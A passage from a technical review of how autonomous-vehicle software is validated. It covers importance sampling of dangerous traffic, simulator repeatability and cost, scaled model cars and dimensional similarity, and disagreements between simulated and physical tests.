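A sampler that produces such crashes too rarely is harder to detect. Suppose the car in the example has a second weakness, unknown to the tester, that also causes a crash in 1 run in 100,000. The sampler leaves these crashes at their natural frequency, with a weight of about 1. In 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that none occurs. The tester then reports half the true crash rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. If one does occur, it adds 1/10,000 to the estimate, raising it to more than five times the true value. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the estimate from a single experiment can be far off.

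A few runs can also dominate the result when scenarios are long. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios P/q at every time step, and with a hundred or more varying ratios, the weights can vary extremely from run to run. To avoid this, the tester can alter behaviour only at a few decisive moments and leave the ratio at 1 the rest of the time.

### Teaching the traffic when to be dangerous

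*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) was the leading early demonstration of this approach in continuous traffic. It started with a model of natural traffic built from recorded driving. Ten times a second, the model gave each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking.

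At each moment, a measure of danger was used to identify the vehicle most able to cause a crash and the manoeuvre with which it would do so. A neural network then set the probability of that manoeuvre, while all the other vehicles kept driving naturally. The network learned by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, with a penalty for crashes that had large weights. Since almost all driving is uneventful, the researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data so that the network could learn from the dangerous ones. This discarded 99.78% of the time steps in their basic highway experiment.

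That experiment simulated 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs with natural traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy German roundabout, and about 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, so equal weights would have reduced the number of runs needed by about that factor. Because the weights were uneven, the researchers achieved a reduction factor roughly a tenth as large.

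They also checked the results from the trained traffic against 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. The crash rates, types and severities agreed within the precision of the test. But at the crash rate they report, the natural-traffic runs contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to rule out a large error in the total but too few to test each type of crash closely. Another version of the training, in which the network learned from traffic it was itself controlling, produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate, and this would have been hard to notice without the natural-traffic runs.

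Feng and colleagues then tested the method on two tracks in Michigan, using a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS. The car drove on an otherwise empty track while SUMO supplied virtual traffic around it, including the cars that cut in dangerously. The crash estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. The researchers estimated that natural traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many. Nobody could drive that many tests to check, so the track results lack the direct comparison that supports the simulated ones.

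"Unbiased" in this work means that the trained traffic gives the same average result as the simulated natural traffic, but both may differ from real traffic. If the traffic model makes drivers cut in dangerously half as often as real drivers do, the weights carry that error into the estimated crash rate, and further runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The experiments varied only the roads and the moving vehicles, not weather or other conditions.

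### Making the simulated danger realistic

Later work has kept the sampling method and focused on the traffic. The version in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still alters one vehicle at a time, but chooses its behaviour from a mixture of natural and dangerous manoeuvres. This guards against the weakness described above, because if natural behaviour always makes up a share ε of the mixture, no single step can have a weight above 1/ε. The mixture also allows for errors in the simplified car model used to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous.

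A 2026 follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledges that a model built from ordinary driving may produce the wrong number of crashes, because its data contain so few. Its remedy is to add human errors to the simulated traffic and adjust how often each occurs, until the mix of crash types comes as close as possible to real crash statistics. The calculation assumes that the number of crashes from an error rises in proportion to the frequency of that error:

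simulated frequency of crash type k = Σ A(k,i) × p(i)

In this formula, p(i) is how often drivers make error i, and A(k,i) is how much that error contributes to crashes of type k. The assumption makes the problem easy to solve, but it fails where errors combine. If a crash happens only when one driver runs a red light while another is speeding, doubling the frequency of both errors makes the crash four times as frequent, not twice. Even when the totals match, individual simulated crashes may not unfold as real ones do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses that problem with CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

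*TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated runs of Autoware's complete planning software, which crashed once per 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty perception cannot explain the result. A crash rate that high would make the software unfit for any road if it held in real traffic. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the human figure is close to the rate of crashes reported to police, while simulators normally count any contact. Simulated traffic that is harsher than real traffic would also exaggerate it. Testing human drivers, or a car with a known road record, in the same simulated traffic would help separate these explanations.

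### What simulated driving costs

Computing time depends heavily on whether the simulator has to produce sensor data. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed several driving systems on the same kind of machine. In CARLA, a run took 1.5 minutes on average with the simulator's simple built-in driver, 5.6 minutes with the modular system Pylot and 12 minutes with Transfuser, an end-to-end neural network that uses camera and lidar data. These times include the driving software's own computations, so producing sensor data doesn't account for the whole difference. The researchers ran 1,000 scenarios for most setups but only 100 for Transfuser, which they then dropped from further experiments because it needed too much computation.

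The 234 million natural-traffic runs of Feng and colleagues would take one computer more than 5,000 years at 12 minutes each. They were feasible because the simulation modelled vehicle movement without producing camera images. Tests that leave out the sensors can still need a lot of computing time. TeraSim left them out too, but its 6,000 runs took 936 hours on several cloud machines with 36 processor cores each, because every run included Autoware's full planning software.

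If a suitable cloud computer costs $1 an hour, ten million five-minute runs would cost about $830,000, and the 10,000 runs that importance sampling needs would cost about $830. A machine with a powerful graphics processor can cost several times as much, but the ratio between the two costs stays the same.

Besides computing, the cost of simulation includes paying the people who build and maintain it. Klüner and colleagues point out that complex models are expensive to create and maintain, and that a simple one is often enough. A "bicycle model", which treats each pair of wheels as one, is enough for some questions about steering.

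Developers also need to check that each new scenario can be passed, because failing an impossible one is little evidence of a fault in the car. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert driver with access to the simulator's true data, and it succeeded on 95% of the altered routes. They also released tools that reduce the work of building such scenarios. Reconstructing real places saves modelling work too, but the developer has to send a car with sensors to each place, and send it again when the street changes.

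### Why identical runs can end differently

In principle, a simulator should be perfectly repeatable. A starting value, called the seed, determines all the random numbers it uses, for example to decide when a pedestrian steps out. With the same seed, software and settings, the pedestrian should step out at the same moment and the car should brake at the same spot. An engineer could replay a crash until its cause was clear, correct the software and run the scenario again to confirm the fix.

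Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested the repeatability of the CARLA simulator by running six scenarios 1,000 times each. They left out the automated driving system and had cars and pedestrians follow fixed routes at a T-junction, so any variation came from the simulator or the computer. Scenarios with only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. When a car hit a pedestrian, however, the standard deviation of a car's position reached 59 centimetres, which could easily make the difference between a near miss and a crash.

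Most of the variation appeared after collisions or when other programs kept the computer busy. When the researchers discarded everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at 75% or below, the deviation stayed under a centimetre. Rare irregularities are easy to miss, though. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 centimetres, so a tester who repeated the run ten times would probably have seen no irregularity.

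A computer works on many tasks at once and does not always finish them in the same order. The order can affect the results because of rounding, since adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Games also often tie the length of a physics step to the time the computer needed to produce the last image, which keeps play smooth but makes the physics depend on the machine's workload. Chance and colleagues fixed the step length and still found variation. Several engine settings meant to make runs more repeatable did not help much.

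Once an ADS is driving, small differences between runs can grow. A car that is a few millimetres further forward may get a slightly different image, brake one step later and meet another car at the junction instead of passing behind it. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural driving system whose own randomness they had controlled. In 40 of them, the number of violations, such as collisions or red lights run, differed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes got stuck facing another car and sometimes hit it. Collisions with other vehicles varied more than any other type of violation. In the least stable scenario, the car's behaviour looked the same every time, but a software bug made the simulator report anything from zero to five collisions.

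The same researchers found no variation in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with simpler scenes. Each of the 200 scenarios gave the same result in all ten runs, down to the path of every vehicle. Simulation is therefore not inherently non-deterministic. However, the two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, and the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, so comparing the results doesn't show how much repeatability a developer has to give up for detailed images.

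Amini and colleagues looked at a wider range of setups, also with ten runs per scenario. They judged each run on up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other cars. For each requirement, the table shows how many scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, starting with the most consistent.

| Simulator and driving system | Average time per run | Scenarios that both passed and failed |
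| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 minutes | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 minutes | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 12 minutes | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 2 minutes | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1 minute | 1% |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, so much of the instability depends on what the test contains. On an empty road, small differences between runs have little effect. A tester could not dismiss most of the changed results as obvious glitches. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 unstable scenarios and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared. In 28 of the 40, every run looked like normal driving.

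These figures come from older versions of CARLA, and Osikowicz and colleagues note that a later release should be more repeatable, particularly in how it manages traffic. Variation between runs can also come from the system under test. In one case in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the simulator is deterministic but the lift controller being tested makes random choices. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't log how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene, so two runs with the same settings may contain different traffic without the logs showing it.

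### How many reruns are enough?

Unstable results are most harmful when a developer compares two software releases. If the old release passes a scenario and the new one fails, the engineer can't tell from one run of each whether the update caused the failure. Single runs also miss faults. When Amini and colleagues ran each scenario once with Pylot, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 of 1,000 scenarios. When they ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst result, the count rose to 66.

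Even ten runs of a scenario may be too few. A car that crashes in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of completing ten without a crash, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. As a preliminary check of a simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which scenarios were unstable, so that testers can repeat only those. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each scenario in two simulators and placing more trust in results on which they agree.

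This randomness is less of a problem for estimating crash rates than for debugging. If a scenario ends in a crash in three runs out of ten, its crash probability is about 30%, and a large sample averages over the variation. The estimate is valid only if the variation resembles something that happens on the road, such as small differences in where a car stops. A collision counter that records five crashes when there was one also distorts the average, and repeating the test doesn't correct it.

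## What can a small-scale vehicle show, and what is lost in shrinking it?

A small-scale vehicle can show whether driving software works with real sensors, motors and delays, which a simulator reproduces only as well as its models allow. The results apply to a full-size car only if the two vehicles match in certain ratios of speed, size, mass and grip, and real vehicles seldom match in all of them. Several studies have transferred controllers or data between vehicles of different sizes, but mostly in simulation or between small cars, so there is little evidence from measurements on full-size cars.

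### The cars and the rooms they drive in

*A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 miniature testbeds on 62 characteristics, from sensors to battery life. The testbeds differ most in how much of the equipment is on the car.

Some small-scale cars carry nearly all the sensors and computing they need. Donkey Car, an open-source design at about 1:16, usually steers with one camera and a small on-board computer, and researchers have used it to compare simulated and physical tests. F1TENTH, now also called RoboRacer, is a 1:10 racing car with a lidar and an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a compact computer that can run neural networks. It weighs over 3 kg and its battery typically lasts less than an hour, which is enough for a race. Duckietown is a model town with signs and traffic lights, which Klüner and colleagues put at about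 1:13 scale. Its robots have a front camera, a distance sensor, and sensors for wheel rotation and motion. They turn by driving their two wheels at different speeds, so they are not suitable for studying how a car steers.

Other laboratories keep much of the equipment off the car. The CPM Lab, now at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, has up to 20 cars at 1:18 scale. A ceiling camera locates each car by its LEDs, and a small external PC handles the car's planning, which keeps the cars light. The Cambridge Minicar fleet has up to 20 cars at 1:24 scale and relies on motion-capture cameras around the track.

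These external systems do not represent a car's own localization well. The CPM Lab's camera is accurate to within 3 cm, which corresponds to 54 cm at full size, a large part of the distance between a car and its lane marking. The Cambridge cameras are accurate to 0.2 mm, or about 5 mm at full size, which is better than any car can rely on in an ordinary street.

The test environment can cost more than the vehicle. Tiedemann, Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *Miniature Autonomy as Means to Find New Approaches*, built a van at 1:87, the scale of many model railways, for about 500 euros. It has a camera, a motion sensor and a computer with two chips for neural networks. The model city around it measures only 2 by 1.5 metres but cost about 3,000 euros. Professional motion-capture systems cost more still, which is partly why the CPM Lab chose a single, much cheaper camera. F1TENTH and the CPM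 Lab publish their software and building instructions, so other laboratories can copy their designs for the price of parts and labour. Duckietown also sells ready-made sets.

### What real hardware adds to a simulation

A simulator contains only the faults that somebody has modelled. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (Xu, Betz and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap that grew out of a research workshop, argues that adjustable models of sensors and motors cannot fully capture how real hardware and software behave together. A physical car exposes such problems even when the tester has not anticipated them.

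In an experiment by Bascetta, Farina and colleagues (2020), reported in *A feedback linearisation algorithm for single-track models with structural stability properties*, twelve cameras tracked a 1:10 car but occasionally lost sight of its markers. The controller then had to steer by the last known position while the car kept moving. The car still stayed close to its planned path, which is better evidence of robustness than a simulated run with perfect position data.

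Motors and batteries also cause problems. In *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study* (Kumari, Ronald K. and colleagues, 2025), the motor of a 1:10 car would not start below about 400 revolutions per minute, so the current spiked whenever the car set off. A battery's voltage drops as it drains, so the same throttle command may produce less speed at the end of a session than at the start. F1TENTH cars have a circuit board that keeps the computer's voltage steady, because hard acceleration could otherwise disturb the software as well as the motor.

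Small cars are especially useful for studying cooperative driving, in which vehicles exchange messages to share a road. *Reduced-Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (Xie, Ramezani and Levinson, 2024) reviews experiments in which a central computer sets each car's speed for crossing a junction without traffic lights. One team added "rogue" cars that didn't follow commands or reported false positions. The computer compared each car's actual position with the expected one and, when the difference grew too large, could order the rogue car to slow down and stop. A full-size version of this experiment would require several test vehicles. The miniature version also includes real wireless delays and lost messages, though Xu and colleagues warn that a laboratory network is usually less congested than one on a busy road.

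Crashes do little damage at this size, so Bascetta and colleagues chose a small-scale car for aggressive manoeuvres. For the same reason, Tiedemann and colleagues recommend such cars for early-stage software, including software that learns while it drives.

### Who uses them

Most users of small-scale vehicles in the published literature are researchers and teachers. Of the 23 testbeds that Mokhtarian and colleagues compared, 21 support research on planning and control, but only nine support research on computer vision. Universities teach courses with F1TENTH and Duckietown, and both platforms also have competitions. The CPM Lab runs a contest whose entrants control its cars over the internet.

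Experiments with small-scale vehicles are often simpler than the hardware allows. Xie and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and found that moving obstacles usually had regular shapes and kept a constant speed, whatever the car did. Most studies of convoys used two or three cars, all of the same type. Test runs were short, although a small car is cheap to run for longer. Such experiments can show that a method works in principle, but they hardly test it against the variety of conditions on a street.

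Evidence that commercial developers use small-scale vehicles is harder to find. The companies that Xie and colleagues name, such as Quanser and Yahboom, sell programmable miniature cars for research. A few groups do work in ways that would suit industry. *Testing Autonomous Driving Control Algorithms with Scaled Vehicles* (Tramacere, Tonoli and Castellanos Molina, 2026) describes tests at the Politecnico di Torino in which 1:18 cars drive among virtual pedestrians and vehicles in a 6 by 5 metre arena. The team generates the control code automatically from MATLAB/Simulink models, as car makers do, and treats the small cars as one stage between simulation and a full-size vehicle. Robotaxi companies may run similar tests without publishing them, but the open literature gives little reason to think that developers rely much on miniature cars in their safety cases.

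### How speed, distance and time scale

A 1:10 car at 100 km/h does not behave like a small copy of a real car at 100 km/h. Aircraft and ship designers have long had to find the right speed for their models, and they use a theorem that the physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, give its general form. Suppose an equation links n physical quantities that involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time:

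g(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = 0

An equivalent equation then links only n − k dimensionless groups, which are combinations of those quantities with no units:

G(Π₁, Π₂, …, Πₙ₋ₖ) = 0

Two systems are dynamically similar if they obey the same equation and have the same value for every dimensionless group. Their behaviour then differs only in the scale of lengths, times and forces.

Braking is a simple case. The braking distance d depends on the speed v, the gravitational acceleration g and the friction coefficient μ between tyre and road. These four quantities involve two dimensions, length and time, so two groups remain: gd/v² and μ. Without knowing anything else about braking, an engineer can conclude that gd/v² depends only on μ. Mechanics supplies the rest:

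d = v² / (2μg)

To stop within the same number of car lengths as the real car, a model has to have the same tyre-road friction coefficient μ and the same value of v²/(gL), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and L is the car's length. Because g is the same for both, a model one-tenth as long has to drive √10 (about 3.16) times slower.

| Quantity | Full-size car | 1:10 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
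| Speed | 100 km/h | 32 km/h |
| Braking distance at a friction of 0.8 | 49 m | 4.9 m |
| Deceleration | 0.8 g | 0.8 g |
| Delay before braking | 316 ms | 100 ms |
| Distance covered during that delay | 8.8 m | 0.88 m |

The software's response time is easy to overlook when scaling down a vehicle. On a one-tenth-scale model, distances shrink tenfold but speeds only 3.16-fold, so events happen 3.16 times faster. A model whose software takes 100 milliseconds to respond therefore behaves like a full-size car with a delay of 316 milliseconds. To represent a full-size car with a delay of 100 milliseconds, the model has to respond in about 32 milliseconds.

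The same arithmetic explains why the crashes are so mild. A 1:10 copy made of the same materials has a thousandth of the mass and, at the matching speed, a ten-thousandth of the kinetic energy.

### When the tyres demand a different speed

Steering involves more quantities than braking. Engineers often describe it with the bicycle model, also called the single-track model. In the version that Bascetta and colleagues use, one equation balances the sideways forces and the other the turning moments:

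m v (β′ + ω) = −(C_f + C_r) β + (C_r l_r − C_f l_f) ω/v + C_f δ

I ω′ = (C_r l_r − C_f l_f) β − (C_f l_f² + C_r l_r²) ω/v + C_f l_f δ

Here δ is the steering angle, ω is how fast the car rotates, and β is the angle between where it points and where it is going. A prime marks a rate of change. The car has mass m and moment of inertia I, which measures its resistance to rotation. Its centre of mass is l_f behind the front axle and l_r ahead of the rear one. C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, the sideways force they produce per radian of slip.

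With L now standing for the distance between the axles, the car's response to steering depends on seven quantities: m, I, l_f, L, C_f, C_r and v. They involve three dimensions, which leaves four groups:

l_f/L,  C_r/C_f,  I/(mL²),  mv²/(C_f L)

The first three describe the car, and a builder can adjust them by moving weights or changing tyres. The last sets the speed, and it contains tyre stiffness where the braking group contains gravity, so the two groups can require the same model to run at different speeds.

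Kumari and colleagues matched a 1:10 radio-controlled car to the Rivian R1T, an electric pickup truck. They balanced the car on a sheet of acrylic to set its centre of mass, and hung it from two wires and timed its swings to measure its moment of inertia. To match the dimensionless groups for steering, the model had to drive at 0.416 times the truck's speed. It could not also match v²/(gL), which required 0.31 times the truck's speed because the truck's wheelbase is 10.7 times as long as the model's.

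The difference comes from the tyres, which, by the values Kumari and colleagues used, are about 1.8 times as stiff on the model as on the truck, relative to vehicle weight. At the speed at which its steering response matches the truck's, the model therefore corners with 1.8 times the truck's sideways acceleration. A bend that the truck takes at 0.45 g, little more than half its grip at a friction coefficient of 0.8, would require 0.83 g from the model, which would slide. The model could therefore reproduce ordinary lane changes well but still misrepresent an emergency swerve.

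Even these numbers are rough, because Rivian's tyre stiffness figures were not available and Kumari and colleagues used typical or earlier values for both vehicles. Three of the groups in their larger model, which includes the motor, also did not match. The small car had a slightly lower relative moment of inertia, about 2.5 times the relative drag in its drivetrain, and a much less efficient motor.

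### What does not shrink

The single-track model assumes level ground and ignores roll, pitch and the shift of weight onto the front wheels during braking, so two vehicles can match in all four groups and still differ in these respects. Kumari and colleagues' car had no brake pads and slowed down through its motor, and Tiedemann and colleagues' van had no springs or dampers. Mokhtarian and colleagues add that small cars reproduce tyre wear, changing loads, sloping roads and aquaplaning poorly or not at all.

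Shrinking the vehicle and its surroundings preserves the size of objects in the camera image but speeds up their motion. A figure a tenth as tall at a tenth of the distance covers the same number of pixels. At the matching speed, however, the scene moves through the picture 3.16 times as fast, so the same exposure time gives 3.16 times as much blur. The faster motion also lowers the effective frame rate. Tiedemann and colleagues' camera delivered ten images a second, which on a 1:87 vehicle at its matching speed would correspond to about one image a second on a real van.

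Lidar must be more precise on a small-scale vehicle than on a full-size car. An error of 3 cm in a measured distance hardly matters on a street, but on a 1:10 track it corresponds to 30 cm at full scale. The small vehicle hardly needs long range, which is expensive on a full-size car, so a tester learns little about whether the real sensor would detect a dark-clothed pedestrian 80 metres away.

The lighting is usually unrealistic as well. Most of these tracks are indoors, with steady lamps and clean road markings. Tiedemann and colleagues varied the lighting, the colour of the road surface and the quality of the markings, which helps, but a model city still has no low sun or wet asphalt.

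A model car must process information faster than a full-size car, but it can carry only a small computer. In the scenario with the parked van, a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, which would reach her in 2 seconds without braking. On a 1:10 track, she is 1.5 metres away, and a car travelling at the equivalent speed of 5.4 mph would reach her in 0.6 seconds. To run road detection on their van, Tiedemann and colleagues had to convert the neural network to 8-bit numbers and shrink its images to 128 by 256 pixels. They regard such limits as an advantage because engineers have to find simpler methods. For validation, the limits are a drawback because the model no longer runs the same software as the full-size car.

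A tester can give the software more time by driving slowly, but the tyres then need very little grip. In one test by Bascetta and colleagues, the car followed a circle with a radius of 1 metre at about half a metre per second, which used roughly a tenth of the available grip, even on their slippery carpet. The test provides some evidence about the steering software but almost none about how the car behaves near the limit of grip.

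People do not react faster when the car is smaller. Some testbeds let a person drive a miniature car with a steering wheel and pedals while watching video from its camera. If that person takes one second to react, the 1:10 car behaves like a full-size car whose driver takes more than three seconds. Xie and colleagues consider small cars unsuitable for studying how people drive or how they take over from an automated system.

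### Has anyone carried results from one size to another?

In theory, a controller can transfer exactly from a small vehicle to a full-size one. *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) proves that if the dimensionless description of the vehicle and its task is the same at both sizes, converting the units of a controller that is optimal at one size makes it optimal at the other. For example, if the small vehicle's controller brakes at 0.7 g when it is 6 metres from an obstacle at 32 km/h, the full-size controller should brake at 0.7 g when it is 60 metres away at 100 km/h. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, so it also covers neural networks. But the condition is strict, because the description has to include everything that affects the best action, including the motor's limits. The paper's examples, a pendulum and a car on a slippery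 surface, are numerical.

Kir Hromatko and colleagues applied the idea to model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They used 50 trial runs to tune such a controller to race a car 6 cm long and weighing 43 grams. Then they gave the same settings to a car 4 metres long and weighing 1,500 kg, on a track enlarged to match. The larger car drove close to the ideal racing line without further tuning.

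Both cars were simulated. The method chooses the larger car's remaining properties so that its dimensionless groups equal the small car's, and the controller planned with the same equations that moved the simulated car. The transfer therefore had to work if the algebra was right. The experiment confirms that the method is sound and practical to program, but does not test whether a real small car and a real large one are similar enough for a transfer to work. Kir Hromatko and colleagues acknowledge that exact similarity is difficult to achieve, and suggest using the distance between two vehicles' groups to judge how far to trust a transfer.

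*Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning* (Therrien, Lecompte and Girard, 2023) shows how much changes when the vehicles are real. The researchers used two 1:10 cars, one with a lengthened chassis, and a 1:5 car. They tried to predict where a car would stop after braking hard, with or without the wheels turned. Each car made 540 stops on three surfaces, from 1 to 3.5 metres per second. The researchers trained one set of models on the raw measurements and another on dimensionless groups.

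| Training data | Gain in accuracy from dimensionless groups, simulated cars | The same gain, real cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three cars pooled | 4.8 times as accurate | 1.11 times |
| One car, used to predict another | 11.8 times as accurate | 1.05 times |

The second row is closer to what a developer would want from a miniature car, which is to predict one vehicle's behaviour from tests on another. In this case, the dimensionless model's advantage almost disappeared on real cars. For the distance travelled forwards, which matters most in an emergency stop, it did worse than the ordinary model, with an average error of 38 cm instead of 30 cm. Therrien and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to noisy measurements, complicated tyre-ground contact, and influences missing from their list of variables. All three would also affect a comparison with a full-size car, and the largest vehicle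 tested here had a wheelbase of less than half a metre.

The work of Kumari and colleagues comes closest to a full-size vehicle because it concerns a commercially available truck. They drove the small car through a scaled-down speed profile, with and without lane changes, and measured its energy use. They found that lane changes raised energy use per metre by 17% and 19% in two drives. A simulation of the truck gave increases of 12% and 18%, so the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect and roughly on its size.

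The small car did much worse at matching absolute consumption. Its consumption came within 8% to 25% of the simulated truck's, but only after the researchers had given the simulated truck the small car's inefficient motor, moment of inertia and drivetrain drag. The actual truck's official rating, scaled down, is less than half of what the model used on a straight road. Part of that gap may come from the different driving cycles, but nobody drove the truck for the study, so the comparison cannot show how much.

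None of these studies tuned a controller on a physical small car and then measured its performance on a physical full-size one. Tramacere and colleagues include that step in their method, but the collision-avoidance and overtaking results they report come from 1:18 cars. Xie and colleagues found few comparisons with real vehicles in the literature and recommend more of them. A convincing comparison would use the small car's results to predict the full-size car's path and stopping distance before anyone drove it. For now, if software fails on a miniature car, developers have good reason to look for the same fault at full size, but a pass is weak evidence about braking, grip or detection on a street.

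## Do simulators, small-scale vehicles and full-size vehicles give the same results?

Simulators and physical vehicles often give the same results, but they disagree too often for one to replace the other. In one experiment, a miniature car failed every simulated run of a scenario and passed every physical one. With different software, the same car passed every simulated run and failed half of the physical ones. The best evidence from a full-size car on a test track comes from only 23 runs. Researchers have studied the step from a miniature car to a full-size one least. Of the 235 studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a large one.

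### False confidence and false alarms

When a developer runs the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle, the results can disagree in two ways. False confidence is when the vehicle passes in simulation but fails the physical test, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| | Passes on the physical vehicle | Fails on the physical vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes in simulation** | Correct pass | False confidence |
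| **Fails in simulation** | False alarm | Correct failure |

In a simulated test, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van. If the simulator draws her with an unusually sharp outline, perception software may detect her earlier than it would on a street, and the developer misses a fault. If the simulated brakes respond too slowly, the simulated car hits her when the real car would have stopped.

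False confidence is usually the more dangerous error, because the fault stays in the car. A developer can reduce it by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring the car to stop at least a metre short of the pedestrian. A stricter test passes fewer dangerous cars, but it also fails more safe ones.

A single agreement rate does not show which kind of error occurred. Suppose a car would fail 2 of 100 physical tests but passes all 100 in the simulator. The simulator agrees with the physical tests 98% of the time, yet misses both failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish all four counts (both pass, both fail, only the simulated test fails, only the physical test fails) and separate routine scenarios from those in which the car only just passes or fails.

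Results also differ by chance. If a scenario ends in a collision half the time on both platforms, one run on each will give different results half the time, even with a perfect simulator. Running each test only once can't show whether a difference comes from chance or from a reality gap.

### A miniature car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella describe their work as the first to compare simulated and physical testing of a complete self-driving car. They used a 1:16-scale Donkey Car, which drove at up to 5 km/h, without traffic, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. For the digital twin, they built the track from a photograph of the real one and matched the real camera's height, field of view and frame rate.

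Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered the car from camera images. The researchers trained two versions of each, one on 30 laps driven by hand in the simulator and the other on 30 laps of the physical track. The comparison is therefore between separately trained versions, and part of any difference may come from their training.

All six networks drove 50 laps in their own environment without leaving the track. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulator and track, but the cars did not follow the same paths, so comparing only the commands would have made the simulator look accurate. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because real images are noisier and real wheels take time to respond.

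The researchers then made the task harder by altering the camera images in software. They tested three networks with 19 kinds of degradation, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five strengths, which gave 285 conditions. They also tested 36 conditions with adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern computed to make a particular network steer the wrong way. They ran one lap per condition in each environment, for a total of 642 laps.

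Each lap received a severity score. A clean lap scored 0, leaving the track and returning scored 2 to 6, and leaving without returning scored 11 to 15. Failures earlier in the lap scored higher.

| Change to the images | Same severity | Worse on the physical track | Worse in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded (285 conditions) | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
| Adversarial (36 conditions) | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

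With degraded images, the car failed in 197 of the 285 conditions in simulation and in 206 on the physical track, a difference of only three percentage points. The results for individual conditions agreed much less, so the simulator would have given a developer a nearly correct estimate of how often these networks fail, but would often have been misleading about which conditions cause failure. The failures were also milder in simulation, where the car left the track for good 152 times, compared with 191 times on the physical track.

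In a further analysis, Stocco and colleagues found that the car failed on the physical track in 25 of the 86 conditions it had passed in simulation, a false-confidence rate of 29%. The published counts also imply that roughly one in ten simulated failures was a false alarm. Neither rate would hold in ordinary driving, because the tests overall were so harsh that the physical car failed nearly three quarters of them. When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct predictions of failure.

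Each condition was run for one lap in each environment, so some of the disagreements were probably due to chance. This casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the overall pattern, since chance alone would not make the physical result worse in 76 conditions and better in only 44.

The adversarial images gave the opposite result, with no case worse on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the adversarial pattern. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone. That would be cautious but wasteful, since Chauffeur failed under 8 of its 12 attacks in simulation and none on the physical track, which makes all 8 failures false alarms. Much of the agreement between the two environments came from DAVE-2, which failed under all 12 attacks in both. The researchers also added the pattern to the images in software, so the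 result is little evidence about the effect of a misleading pattern painted on a road sign.

### Choosing physical tests by the network's uncertainty

If a driving system can pass tests in a simulator that it would fail on a physical vehicle, the developer has to repeat some of the passed tests on the vehicle. Stocco and colleagues tried to identify the most doubtful passes using the network's uncertainty during the simulated lap.

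They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, in which the network processes the same image many times with a different random set of its internal connections switched off each time. The more the resulting steering angles vary, the higher the uncertainty. In the simulator, the network processed each image 64 times.

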